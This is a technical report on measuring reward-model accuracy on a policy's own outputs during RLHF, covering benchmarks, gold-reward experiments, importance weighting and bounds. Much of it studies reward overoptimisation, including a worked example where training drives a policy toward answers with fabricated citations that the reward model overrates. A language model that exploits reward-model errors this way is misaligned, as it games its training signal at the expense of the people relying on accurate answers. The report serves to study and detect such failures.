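# Measuring Reward Model Accuracy on the Policy's Own Outputs During Training

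## Reward models, policies and how both are trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it where nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, as with summaries, advice or the tone of a reply. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score answers in their place. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

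A reward model stands in for human raters because people could score only a small fraction of the answers produced in training. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a training run takes thousands or even millions of batches, and every answer in every batch needs a score. A reward model that makes errors will pass them on to the policy. The policy's answers also change with every update, so a reward model that was accurate at the start may not be accurate later.

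### One answer through the training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, shows the loop in a simple form. The starting policy was a language model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Suppose the next prompt is a post from a man who wants tips for a first date at the beach. The policy generates a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward model takes the post and the finished summary as input and outputs a single number, without any person reading the summary. A frozen copy of the starting policy computes the probability it would have given the same summary, which goes into a penalty described below. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of a high-scoring summary more likely and those of a low-scoring one less likely,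 so a slightly different policy summarises the next post.

This training loop can work very well. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to human-written summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only on human examples, to the human-written ones 43% of the time.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

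The raw material is a set of comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label for the one a person preferred. Developers usually start from a copy of a language model and add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They then fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

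P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A score difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log P over all comparisons. −log P is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair it ranks wrongly by one point, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the weights.

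The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing scores from two reward models requires putting them on a common scale first. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

The usual check on a fitted reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks the same way as the reference label. This measure ignores the size of the score difference, so a pair ranked correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly by 5. The labels also limit how high pairwise accuracy can go. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. With labels like these, a reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 75%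 could be mediocre or about as good as the labels can reveal.

A generative judge does the same job without the added layer. Developers give a language model written instructions, the prompt and both answers, and it generates a short assessment and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. It can also grade one answer at a time. The instructions contain the criteria, so developers can change the criteria without collecting new preference data, although some do train models specially for judging. However, generating the text takes extra compute, and judges are sensitive to irrelevant features. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of instructions that tells the judge not to favour an answer for its position or length. Pairwise accuracy applies to both judges and scalar reward models, since both can rank a pair of answers.

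### How the score changes the policy

For each answer, policy-gradient algorithms combine the direction of weight change that would make the answer more likely with the advantage, a number that measures how much better the answer scored than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in the summarisation project, estimates the expected score with an additional network called the value function. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token, it divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the policy that generated the batch, and its objective gives no further reward for pushing this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. The ratio is an importance weight, which can also be used to reuse old labels on a new policy.

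Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates the baseline from their scores. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 would give the same advantages, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. GRPO therefore depends heavily on the reward model's ability to rank several answers from a single policy, even when those answers are nearly alike. Some variants omit the division.

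Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The original method uses a fixed dataset of pairs. Online DPO instead samples new pairs from the current policy during training, and a reward model or judge picks the winner of each. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists online methods of this family among the uses of reward models.

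Left to itself, any of these algorithms can carry the policy a long way from where it began. The standard measure of that distance is the KL divergence: take answers from the current policy, compute for each the logarithm of how much likelier it has become since the start, and average. Developers often subtract a multiple of the same logarithm from the reward:

reward = score − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

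With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. Stiennon and colleagues used this KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

Best-of-n selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers like the method because it is simple and its KL divergence from ordinary sampling has a standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so moving further from the original distribution requires a much larger n.

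### What a static benchmark contains

Researchers usually compare reward models on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, answers and preference labels. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) became the most widely used. Its core set has 2,985 prompts on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

Many of the answers came from models sampled for earlier datasets. In one subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. The mathematics subset pairs reference solutions with faulty model solutions, and the coding subsets pair a correct program with a buggy one. Lambert and colleagues built most of these pairs so that the label was known without annotators voting, and people then verified it. A further section, which carries half weight in the final score, reuses test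 sets of ordinary human preferences. Disagreement among annotators is known to limit accuracy on such data to between 60% and 70%.

The score is pairwise accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the designated better answer first, averaged over the sections. Random guessing scores 50%. The best open model in the original paper scored 89.0% overall, with 96.9% on chat and 76.8% on difficult chat. In most of the chat pairs, the two answers came from different models. In reinforcement learning, the reward model has to rank answers that all come from the same policy.

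*RewardBench 2* is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, with answers from 20 models or from human writers. In most domains the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The labels come from pairs of model judges that had to agree, programs that check whether an answer follows an instruction, majority votes on mathematics, and manual inspection. Lambert says generative judges tend to trail other reward models on such tests, but the gap at the top of this one is small, with the best judge scoring 82.1 and the best scalar model 84.1. How well such scores predict the outcome of training has to be tested separately.

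### Gold-reward experiments

Tracking a reward model's accuracy during training requires knowing the true quality of many answers that did not exist when training began. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, judged human labels too expensive for this and used a model instead. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality and called them the gold reward. A policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Policy training and best-of-n selection used only the proxy model's score, called the proxy reward. The gold model then graded the resulting answers.

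The design lets researchers detect overoptimisation, which occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. The proxy-gold gap is the average proxy reward minus the average gold reward on the same answers. Because reward scores have no natural zero, Gao and colleagues first shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

Later versions of the experiment used different models and data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt it from open models with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In half of their set-ups, they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and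 up to 300,000 comparisons.

The researchers gain an unlimited supply of labels. Aouad and colleagues evaluated on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, so a single evaluation required more than a million gold scores, more than any team could buy from human labellers.

In exchange, the design assumes that a proxy falls short of the gold model in roughly the way a real reward model falls short of people. That may not hold, because the gold model and the proxy are both neural networks built on language models. They may share errors that people would not make, and the proxy will then look more accurate than it is. The gold model was also trained on a finite set of judgements, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs become less like that training data, yet the experiment counts them as correct by definition. Artificial noise is also only a rough substitute for human disagreement.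 Flipping a quarter of the labels spreads the errors evenly, whereas people presumably disagree most about close calls. Aouad and colleagues came closer to this pattern by drawing noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them, mostly where the gold scores were close. However, their answers all came from one fixed policy, and they say that tests with human preferences and actual policy training are still to be done.

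### Fitted on some answers, used on others

None of these arrangements uses labelled answers from the policy partway through training. *RewardBench* took its answers from other models and from people. Coste and colleagues drew their comparisons from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Developers usually hold out their test pairs from the same collection as the training pairs, so a good test result shows only that the reward model is accurate on pairs from that collection.

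Stiennon and colleagues partly closed this gap by sending labellers summaries from the current policy as well as from the starting policy, the human references and various baselines. They alternated between gathering large batches of labels and retraining. Between batches, though, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed. The KL penalty limits that change, but Lambert reports that penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards reasoning, and that many developers now switch them off. Much of that training checks answers against a known solution and needs no reward model. Where a reward model or judge still supplies the score and there is no penalty, the policy can drift as far as optimising the score takes it. A reward model that ranked 75% of its held-out pairs correctly before training may do better or worse on the policy's answers a thousand updates later,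 but its held-out accuracy will still be 75%, because neither the pairs nor the reward model has changed.

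## What accuracy on the policy's own outputs means

A reward model has as many pairwise accuracies as there are ways of choosing the pairs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, build this into their definition. They take a prompt, a distribution D over pairs of answers to it, and a reference reward that counts as the truth. Then

accuracy on D = the probability that, for a pair (A, B) from D, score(A) − score(B) has the same sign as truth(A) − truth(B)

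With several prompts, accuracy is the average over the prompts. Two equal scores count as correct only when the true rewards are also equal. Because the definition includes D, accuracy can change even if the reward model doesn't, as happens whenever the pairs come from a policy that is still training.

### Four quantities called accuracy

At least four choices of D are in common use, and people tend to call the result "accuracy" in every case.

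| Quantity | Prompts | Answers | Changes as the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | The benchmark's own | Other models and people | No |
| Held-out accuracy | From the reward model's dataset | Whatever sources supplied that dataset | No |
| Starting-policy accuracy | The policy's training prompts | The policy before reinforcement learning | No |
| On-policy accuracy at step t | The policy's training prompts | The policy at step t | Yes |

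Starting-policy accuracy is on-policy accuracy at step 0. Some papers call it "on-policy" accuracy, so a figure with that label may not apply later in training, such as at step 1,000.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only training prompts and the current policy's answers. Razin and colleagues warn that a benchmark can mislead when its prompts or answers differ much from these. Their experiment shows how much the answers alone can matter. They trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy and how many from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A stronger reward model supplied the true ranking throughout. On one set of prompts, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs from the starting policy. The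 one trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the starting policy's pairs correctly. A developer choosing between the two by UltraFeedback accuracy would have picked the one that ranked this policy's answers less accurately.

Held-out accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares language-model judges trained on answers from three sources: a Llama 3 model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that served as the policy. All the judges improved on validation data from their own source. But the judges trained on other models' answers did not improve results on the downstream tasks, possibly because they did not generalise to the policy's answers.

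This report defines accuracy at step t as the probability that the reward model and the gold model agree on the order of two answers to the same prompt, both sampled from the current policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this definition. The sampling settings should match those used in training, since lowering the temperature, for example, changes the distribution of answers even if the weights stay the same.

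### Calibration, the proxy-gold gap and regret

Accuracy ignores the size of score differences, so it also misses reward variance, which is the spread of scores across a policy's answers to a prompt. Reward variance affects how fast the policy learns. Three other measures capture things that accuracy leaves out.

A reward model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For two outputs scored one point apart, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scored one is preferred, so a calibrated model ranks 73% of such pairs correctly. Doubling every score would leave the model's accuracy unchanged but raise the predicted probability for those pairs to 88%.

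Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration and ranking separately on a policy's own answers. They trained a small policy on mathematics problems, using as its reward a judge's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct. They had calibrated the judge beforehand on 1,024 answers from four other models and then left it unchanged. They marked all 25,600 answers in the run against an answer key that the judge never saw. The judge slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy, with an average reward that stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true value. In a second run, on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, with an average reward of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. Its ranking worsened less. A correct answer had a 96% chance of outscoring an incorrect one in the first run and an 89% chance in the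 second.

Those last two percentages pool answers to different problems, so they don't measure on-policy accuracy as defined above. A judge can raise its score on such a measure by telling easy problems from hard ones. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so Agnihotri and Kapoor also examined each group of eight answers separately. When only one answer in the group was correct, the judge scored it highest 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Picking one answer out of eight is harder than ranking a pair, but it is closer to what GRPO requires.

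The proxy-gold gap compares average rewards instead of rankings. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the gap depends on the units and zero point of the scores. Subtracting the gap measured at the start of training removes the effect of the zero point but not of the units. Errors can also cancel in the average. A reward model that overrates half the answers by one point and underrates the rest by one point has a gap of zero but may still rank many pairs wrongly.

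Regret is the true reward that a target policy would earn minus the true reward that the trained policy earns. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) uses as its target the policy that would result from training on the true reward with a KL penalty. Regret can be large even when the proxy-gold gap is zero. Suppose a reward model gives every answer the same score, equal to the starting policy's average true reward. The policy learns nothing from it, so the gap is zero, but the regret is all the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought.

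### From the old policy's answers to the new one's

Developers usually have labels for an earlier policy's answers and want to know about the current policy's. An identity called the change of measure connects the two. Let e(y) be any measure of the reward model's error on answer y, and let p_old(y) and p_new(y) be the probabilities of that answer under the two policies. Then

average error under the new policy
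= Σ p_new(y) × e(y)
= Σ p_old(y) × [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × e(y)
= average of w(y) × e(y) under the old policy

The ratio w(y) is the importance weight. The second line only multiplies and divides by p_old(y), so the identity is exact if the old policy gives positive probability to every answer the new one can produce. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models meet this condition in principle, because they assign positive probability to every sequence of tokens.

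The weight of a pair of answers is the product of the two answers' weights. If one answer has become 10 times as likely and the other 3 times as likely, their pair has a weight of 30. The chance that a person prefers one answer to the other cancels out of the weight because it does not depend on which policy wrote them. If e is 1 for a misranked pair and 0 otherwise, on-policy accuracy is one minus the weighted average of e over the old pairs.

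The identity leads to a limit on how far the average score can go wrong. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

|average proxy reward − average true reward| ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution)

where the left side uses the current policy's answers. This is the size of the proxy-gold gap. The proof writes the gap as a weighted average of errors on the training distribution and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-squares.

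The bound is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution multiplied by C, the root-mean-square importance weight. C equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution is from the training distribution. C is 1 when the two match and grows as the policy makes previously rare answers common. For example, a training error of 0.05 with C at 4 allows a gap of up to 0.2. Collecting more preference data of the same kind can reduce the training error, but only labels on answers closer to the current policy's can reduce C.

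Changes in prompts also contribute. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy's answers. Suppose coding questions make up 20% of the prompts in the preference data and 60% of those in policy training. The factor for prompts is then √(0.6²/0.2 + 0.4²/0.8), or about 1.41, before the policy has changed.

The bound has limited practical use as a number. Computing it requires the squared error of the scores, which normally can't be calculated from pairwise labels. Applying the same inequality to misranked pairs avoids that problem but gives a weak bound. If a reward model misranks 25% of the old pairs, the square root of that share is 0.5, so the bound on the share of new pairs it misranks reaches 100% when the root-mean-square pair weight is 2.

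It is also only an upper limit, so a larger distance doesn't always mean a larger error. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely answers, one of which the proxy overrates by 1 point. Moving the policy a long way towards one of the other answers (a KL divergence of 0.28) reduces the gap from 0.33 to 0.15. A tiny move towards the overrated answer (a KL divergence of 0.013) raises the gap to 0.40.

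Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same distance to limit the damage to true reward. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. If the correlation is ρ, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations, the guarantee of any improvement disappears once χ² passes 11. In their language-model experiment, training without a penalty took the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, although proxy and truth had correlated on the starting policy's answers.

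### Why training seeks out high-scoring errors

A policy in training does not drift at random. Suppose it has reached the best possible trade-off between reward and a KL penalty of strength β. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another can then bring no further gain, so score(y) − β × log w(y) must be the same for every answer. Rearranged, this gives

p_new(y) = p_start(y) × e^(score(y)/β) / Z

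where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Higuchi and colleagues call this an exponential tilt of the starting policy. Each extra point of score multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The multiplication is the same whether the extra point reflects quality or a mistake. Real training runs usually stop short of this optimum, so the formula describes the direction of travel better than the exact destination.

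For this reason, Higuchi and colleagues argue, a small prediction error under the starting policy does not guarantee a good trained policy. Wahi gives an example with five possible answers. One proxy gives its highest scores to two poor answers that together make up 4% of the starting policy's output. As the tilt strengthens, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. A second proxy overrates the most common answer, and the true reward falls from the start. Applying Razin and colleagues' definition to Wahi's numbers gives the first proxy an accuracy of 96% under the starting policy and the second 50%, so a check before training would pass the first and catch only the second.

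### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One answer in a thousand from the starting policy has a certain flaw, such as a fabricated citation. All the sound answers are equally good, and the reward model gives them the same score. A flawed answer is worth 1 unit less than a sound one, but the reward model scores it 5 units higher. The reward model therefore misranks every pair of one flawed and one sound answer, and it makes no other mistakes.

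The tilt multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by e^(5/β). At β = 1 that factor is 148, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into roughly 1 to 7. At β = 0.5 it is about 22,000, and the same starting odds become 22 to 1.

| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed share of answers | 0.1% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| KL divergence from the start (nats) | 0 | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Mixed pairs, both answers from the current policy | 0.2% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
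| Accuracy, both answers from the current policy | 99.8% | 77.5% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy, current answer against starting answer | 99.8% | 87.0% | 4.4% |
| Average true reward (sound answer = 0) | −0.001 | −0.13 | −0.96 |
| Proxy-gold gap | 0.006 | 0.78 | 5.74 |

(KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.) The change of measure reproduces these figures. At β = 1, a flawed answer is 129 times as likely as before and a sound one 0.87 times as likely, so a mixed pair has a weight of 113. Multiplying the original 0.2% by 113 gives 22.5%. The bound of Tang and colleagues is almost exact here because the policy moves straight towards the reward model's only error. The root-mean-square training error is 0.19 and C is 4.2, so the bound on the gap is 0.79, and the actual gap is 0.78.

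At β = 0.5 nearly all of the policy's answers are flawed, yet the reward model's on-policy accuracy has recovered to 91.7%. The reward model errs only when it compares a flawed answer with a sound one, and the policy now rarely produces sound answers, so accuracy rises without any improvement in the reward model. In 91.5% of pairs both answers are flawed, and the reward model correctly treats them as equals. Accuracy is lowest, at 50%, when half the answers are flawed, at a β of about 0.72. A team that measured accuracy only at the start and end of such a run would see a fall from 99.8% to 91.7% and might conclude that little had gone wrong.

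The collapse shows up when each current answer is paired with one from the starting policy. Nearly all of these pairs now contain one flawed answer and one sound one, and the reward model ranks only 4.4% of them correctly. An audit therefore needs both pairs from within the current policy and cross-policy pairs, in which the second answer comes from an earlier checkpoint or a fixed reference set.

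An audit should report within-policy and cross-policy accuracy separately because they measure different things. Within-policy accuracy describes the signal for the next update, since GRPO and similar methods compare answers from a single policy. It also gives the earlier warning in this example. When β is 1, it is 77.5% while cross-policy accuracy is 87.0%, and it remains the lower of the two until the flaw appears in half of all answers. Cross-policy accuracy measures how well the reward model detects whether the policy has become better or worse since the earlier checkpoint. On its own, it could make the reward model look better than it is, because answers from two different models often differ in obvious ways, as they do in most of RewardBench's chat pairs. A reward model that ranks those pairs correctly may still fail on two similar answers from one policy.

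### What old labels are worth

A team could use the change of measure to estimate on-policy accuracy from its old labelled pairs instead of buying new labels. It would weight each pair by how much more likely the pair has become under the current policy. The identity is exact for averages over infinitely many pairs, but with a finite number, a few heavily weighted pairs can largely determine the estimate.

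The usual gauge of this problem is the effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define it as the number of fresh draws from the new distribution that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted old ones. The standard approximation is

effective sample size ≈ N / (average squared weight) = N / (1 + χ²)

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) also describes this link with χ². The denominator is the square of C in the reward-shift bound, so a shift that doubles the possible gap cuts the old labels to a quarter of their value.

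In the invented example at β = 1, the average squared weight of a single answer is 0.1294²/0.001 + 0.8706²/0.999, or 17.5. A pair contains two independent answers, so its average squared weight is 17.5², or 306. By this formula, 10,000 old labelled pairs are worth about 33 fresh ones. At β = 0.5, the average squared weight is 915 for an answer and about 837,000 for a pair, so the 10,000 old pairs are worth about 0.01 of a fresh one.

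A team looking only at its own data might not notice the problem. Among 10,000 pairs from the starting policy, about 20 are mixed and 9,980 contain two sound answers. The sample has only a 1% chance of including even one pair with two flawed answers, the type that makes up 91.5% of pairs at β = 0.5. People often compute the effective sample size from the weights in the sample, using a formula that can never give less than 1. Here it gives about 21. If the team also rescales the weights to add up to one, as is common, the 20 mixed pairs get nearly all the weight, and the estimated accuracy is 2% instead of the true 91.7%.

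The unscaled weights should average about 1, so their average is a useful check. In this sample it is 0.085. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that such a shortfall is likely when the sample is far too small. They also warn against relying on a variance computed from the sample itself.

The effective sample size is a rule of thumb, and Elvira and colleagues criticise it for ignoring which quantity is being estimated. In the invented example, the unscaled weights would give an estimated share of misranked pairs close to the correct 8.3%, because the reward model happens to misrank no pairs of two flawed answers. But the team could not tell from the old labels that the estimate was close. If the reward model ranked pairs of flawed answers at random, the same labels would produce the same estimate, and it would be badly wrong.

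Chatterjee and Diaconis give another rule, based on KL divergence, that reweighting needs a sample of roughly e^KL. It works when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average. For pairs the KL divergence doubles, so a policy 10 nats from its starting point would need about e^20, or 485 million, old pairs. When a few answers carry extreme weights, the rule can greatly underestimate the sample needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^KL never exceeds 1 + χ² and can fall short of it by any amount. At β = 1 in the example, e^KL for pairs is only 2.8, while 1 + χ² is 306. This is because KL averages the logarithm of the weight, as Laidlaw and colleagues explain, while χ² averages the weight itself. A flawed answer that has become 129 times as likely counts as 4.9 in the KL average and 129 in the χ² average. Old labels can therefore lose most of their value even when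 the KL measured during training is low.

Importance weights are still useful for retraining reward models, but only after heavy smoothing. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. With such weights, the old pairs count almost equally, so the weighted accuracy would still effectively be the accuracy on the old policy's answers.

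## How well fixed benchmarks predict the result of training

Developers usually choose reward models by benchmark score, because training a policy with every candidate would cost too much. This makes sense only if higher-scoring reward models also produce better policies. Several groups have tested this assumption by training policies with different reward models and comparing the results with the benchmark scores. They found that benchmarks are good for identifying bad reward models and fairly useful for choosing one for best-of-n selection. Among reasonably good reward models, however, scores are a poor guide to which will produce the best policy.

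### Accuracy under controlled label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same preference data, but randomly flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and answers. They also measured how much gold reward the policy gained by optimising the proxy, as a fraction of what it gained by optimising the gold model with the same settings.

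The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome (1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. The most accurate proxy often failed to produce the best policy. With PPO, its policy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as if it had always come second out of nine. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy could also lead to quite different results.

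This test probably favoured accuracy, because the ten reward models shared a base model and a dataset and differed mainly in the amount of random noise. Reward models on a public leaderboard differ in many other ways.

A simple model shows what accuracy could reveal at best. Suppose that a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Wen and colleagues worked out numerically what accuracy then implies for overoptimisation, but the relation also has a closed form. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then

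accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

average quality gained per point of score gained = ρ²

An extra point of score brings an average of 0.10 points of quality at 60% accuracy, 0.50 at 75%, and 0.90 at 90%. Under these assumptions, optimising an inaccurate score is inefficient but never harmful.

The experimental results did not always fit this account. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly fell even under heavy best-of-n selection. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward fell for nearly every proxy, including some with accuracies similar to those in the first case. Independent noise cannot produce such a fall, so some of the errors must have been concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones best-of-n selects.

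### Whose answers belong in the test

If accuracy on the policy's own answers is what matters, a test built from those answers should predict the result of training better than one built from other models' answers. Wen and colleagues checked this by building each test set from a single model's answers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy on each set and the result of training.

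| Source of the test answers | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mix | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

The policy's answers gave the highest correlation for PPO, but the lead over the original mix was smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.047. They gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n, even though best-of-n selects from exactly this distribution of answers.

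The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues generated many answers to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better answer came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted best when the better answer came from the top and the worse one from the middle. They suggest that PPO optimises harder, so the policy ends up producing highly ranked answers, which the reward model then has to judge correctly.

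This explanation limits what the finding implies about measuring accuracy during training. All the answers attributed to the policy came from the starting model. PPO ran with no KL penalty, so the policy could move far from that model, and the researchers did not sample later checkpoints. Their result is evidence against relying on random pairs from the starting policy, but it doesn't show whether random pairs from the policy at step 1,000 would better predict the result of training.

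The choice of test prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. With PPO, mathematics accuracy lost this advantage, and its correlation with mathematics results was only 0.15. One possible reason is that PPO trains on all the prompts together, so errors in one category can affect behaviour in another. The correlation with PPO results also fell steadily as GPT-4o rewrote more of the test prompts, even where the rewriting kept the meaning. The correlation with best-of-n results was less sensitive to paraphrasing.

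Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. With a fixed budget of noisy comparisons, however, the extra answers brought no significant benefit for PPO. Calibration error was a much worse predictor than accuracy, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

### Useful for best-of-n, insufficient for PPO

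The gap between best-of-n and PPO is much wider among reward models that differ in more than noise. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and used each to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The benchmark score correlated with the resulting performance at 0.87. All the answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The researchers chose this fairly weak model because stronger ones gave too many correct answers for the choice of reward model to matter much.

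They then trained the same model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by how they were made. "Matched" reward models started from the Tulu family, like the policy. Their training data included the Tulu preference data, whose prompts PPO also used. Skywork is a separate preference dataset.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
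|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three matched, with deliberately flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained only on Skywork data | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark clearly distinguishes the reward models with flipped labels. Among the nine good matched models, benchmark scores span almost 19 points, while results after PPO span 1.2 points and show no upward trend. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores did worse than all nine, and the highest-scoring one, at 72.6, improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

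The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about +0.72 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.72 without the three that had flipped labels. A study that includes some very bad reward models can therefore report a strong positive correlation even if the benchmark would mislead a developer choosing among the good ones. Changing benchmarks would not have helped much, since scores on three other benchmarks correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97 across these reward models.

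Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should descend from the same trained model. In one comparison, a reward model that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and learned from the Tulu data scored 69.5 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it reached 56.4. Two reward models that started from the policy's own base model, with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, scored only 58.9 and 60.0, but the policies trained with them reached 60.3 and 59.5. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the policy training for the Llama-based reward models with a weaker KL penalty. They advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

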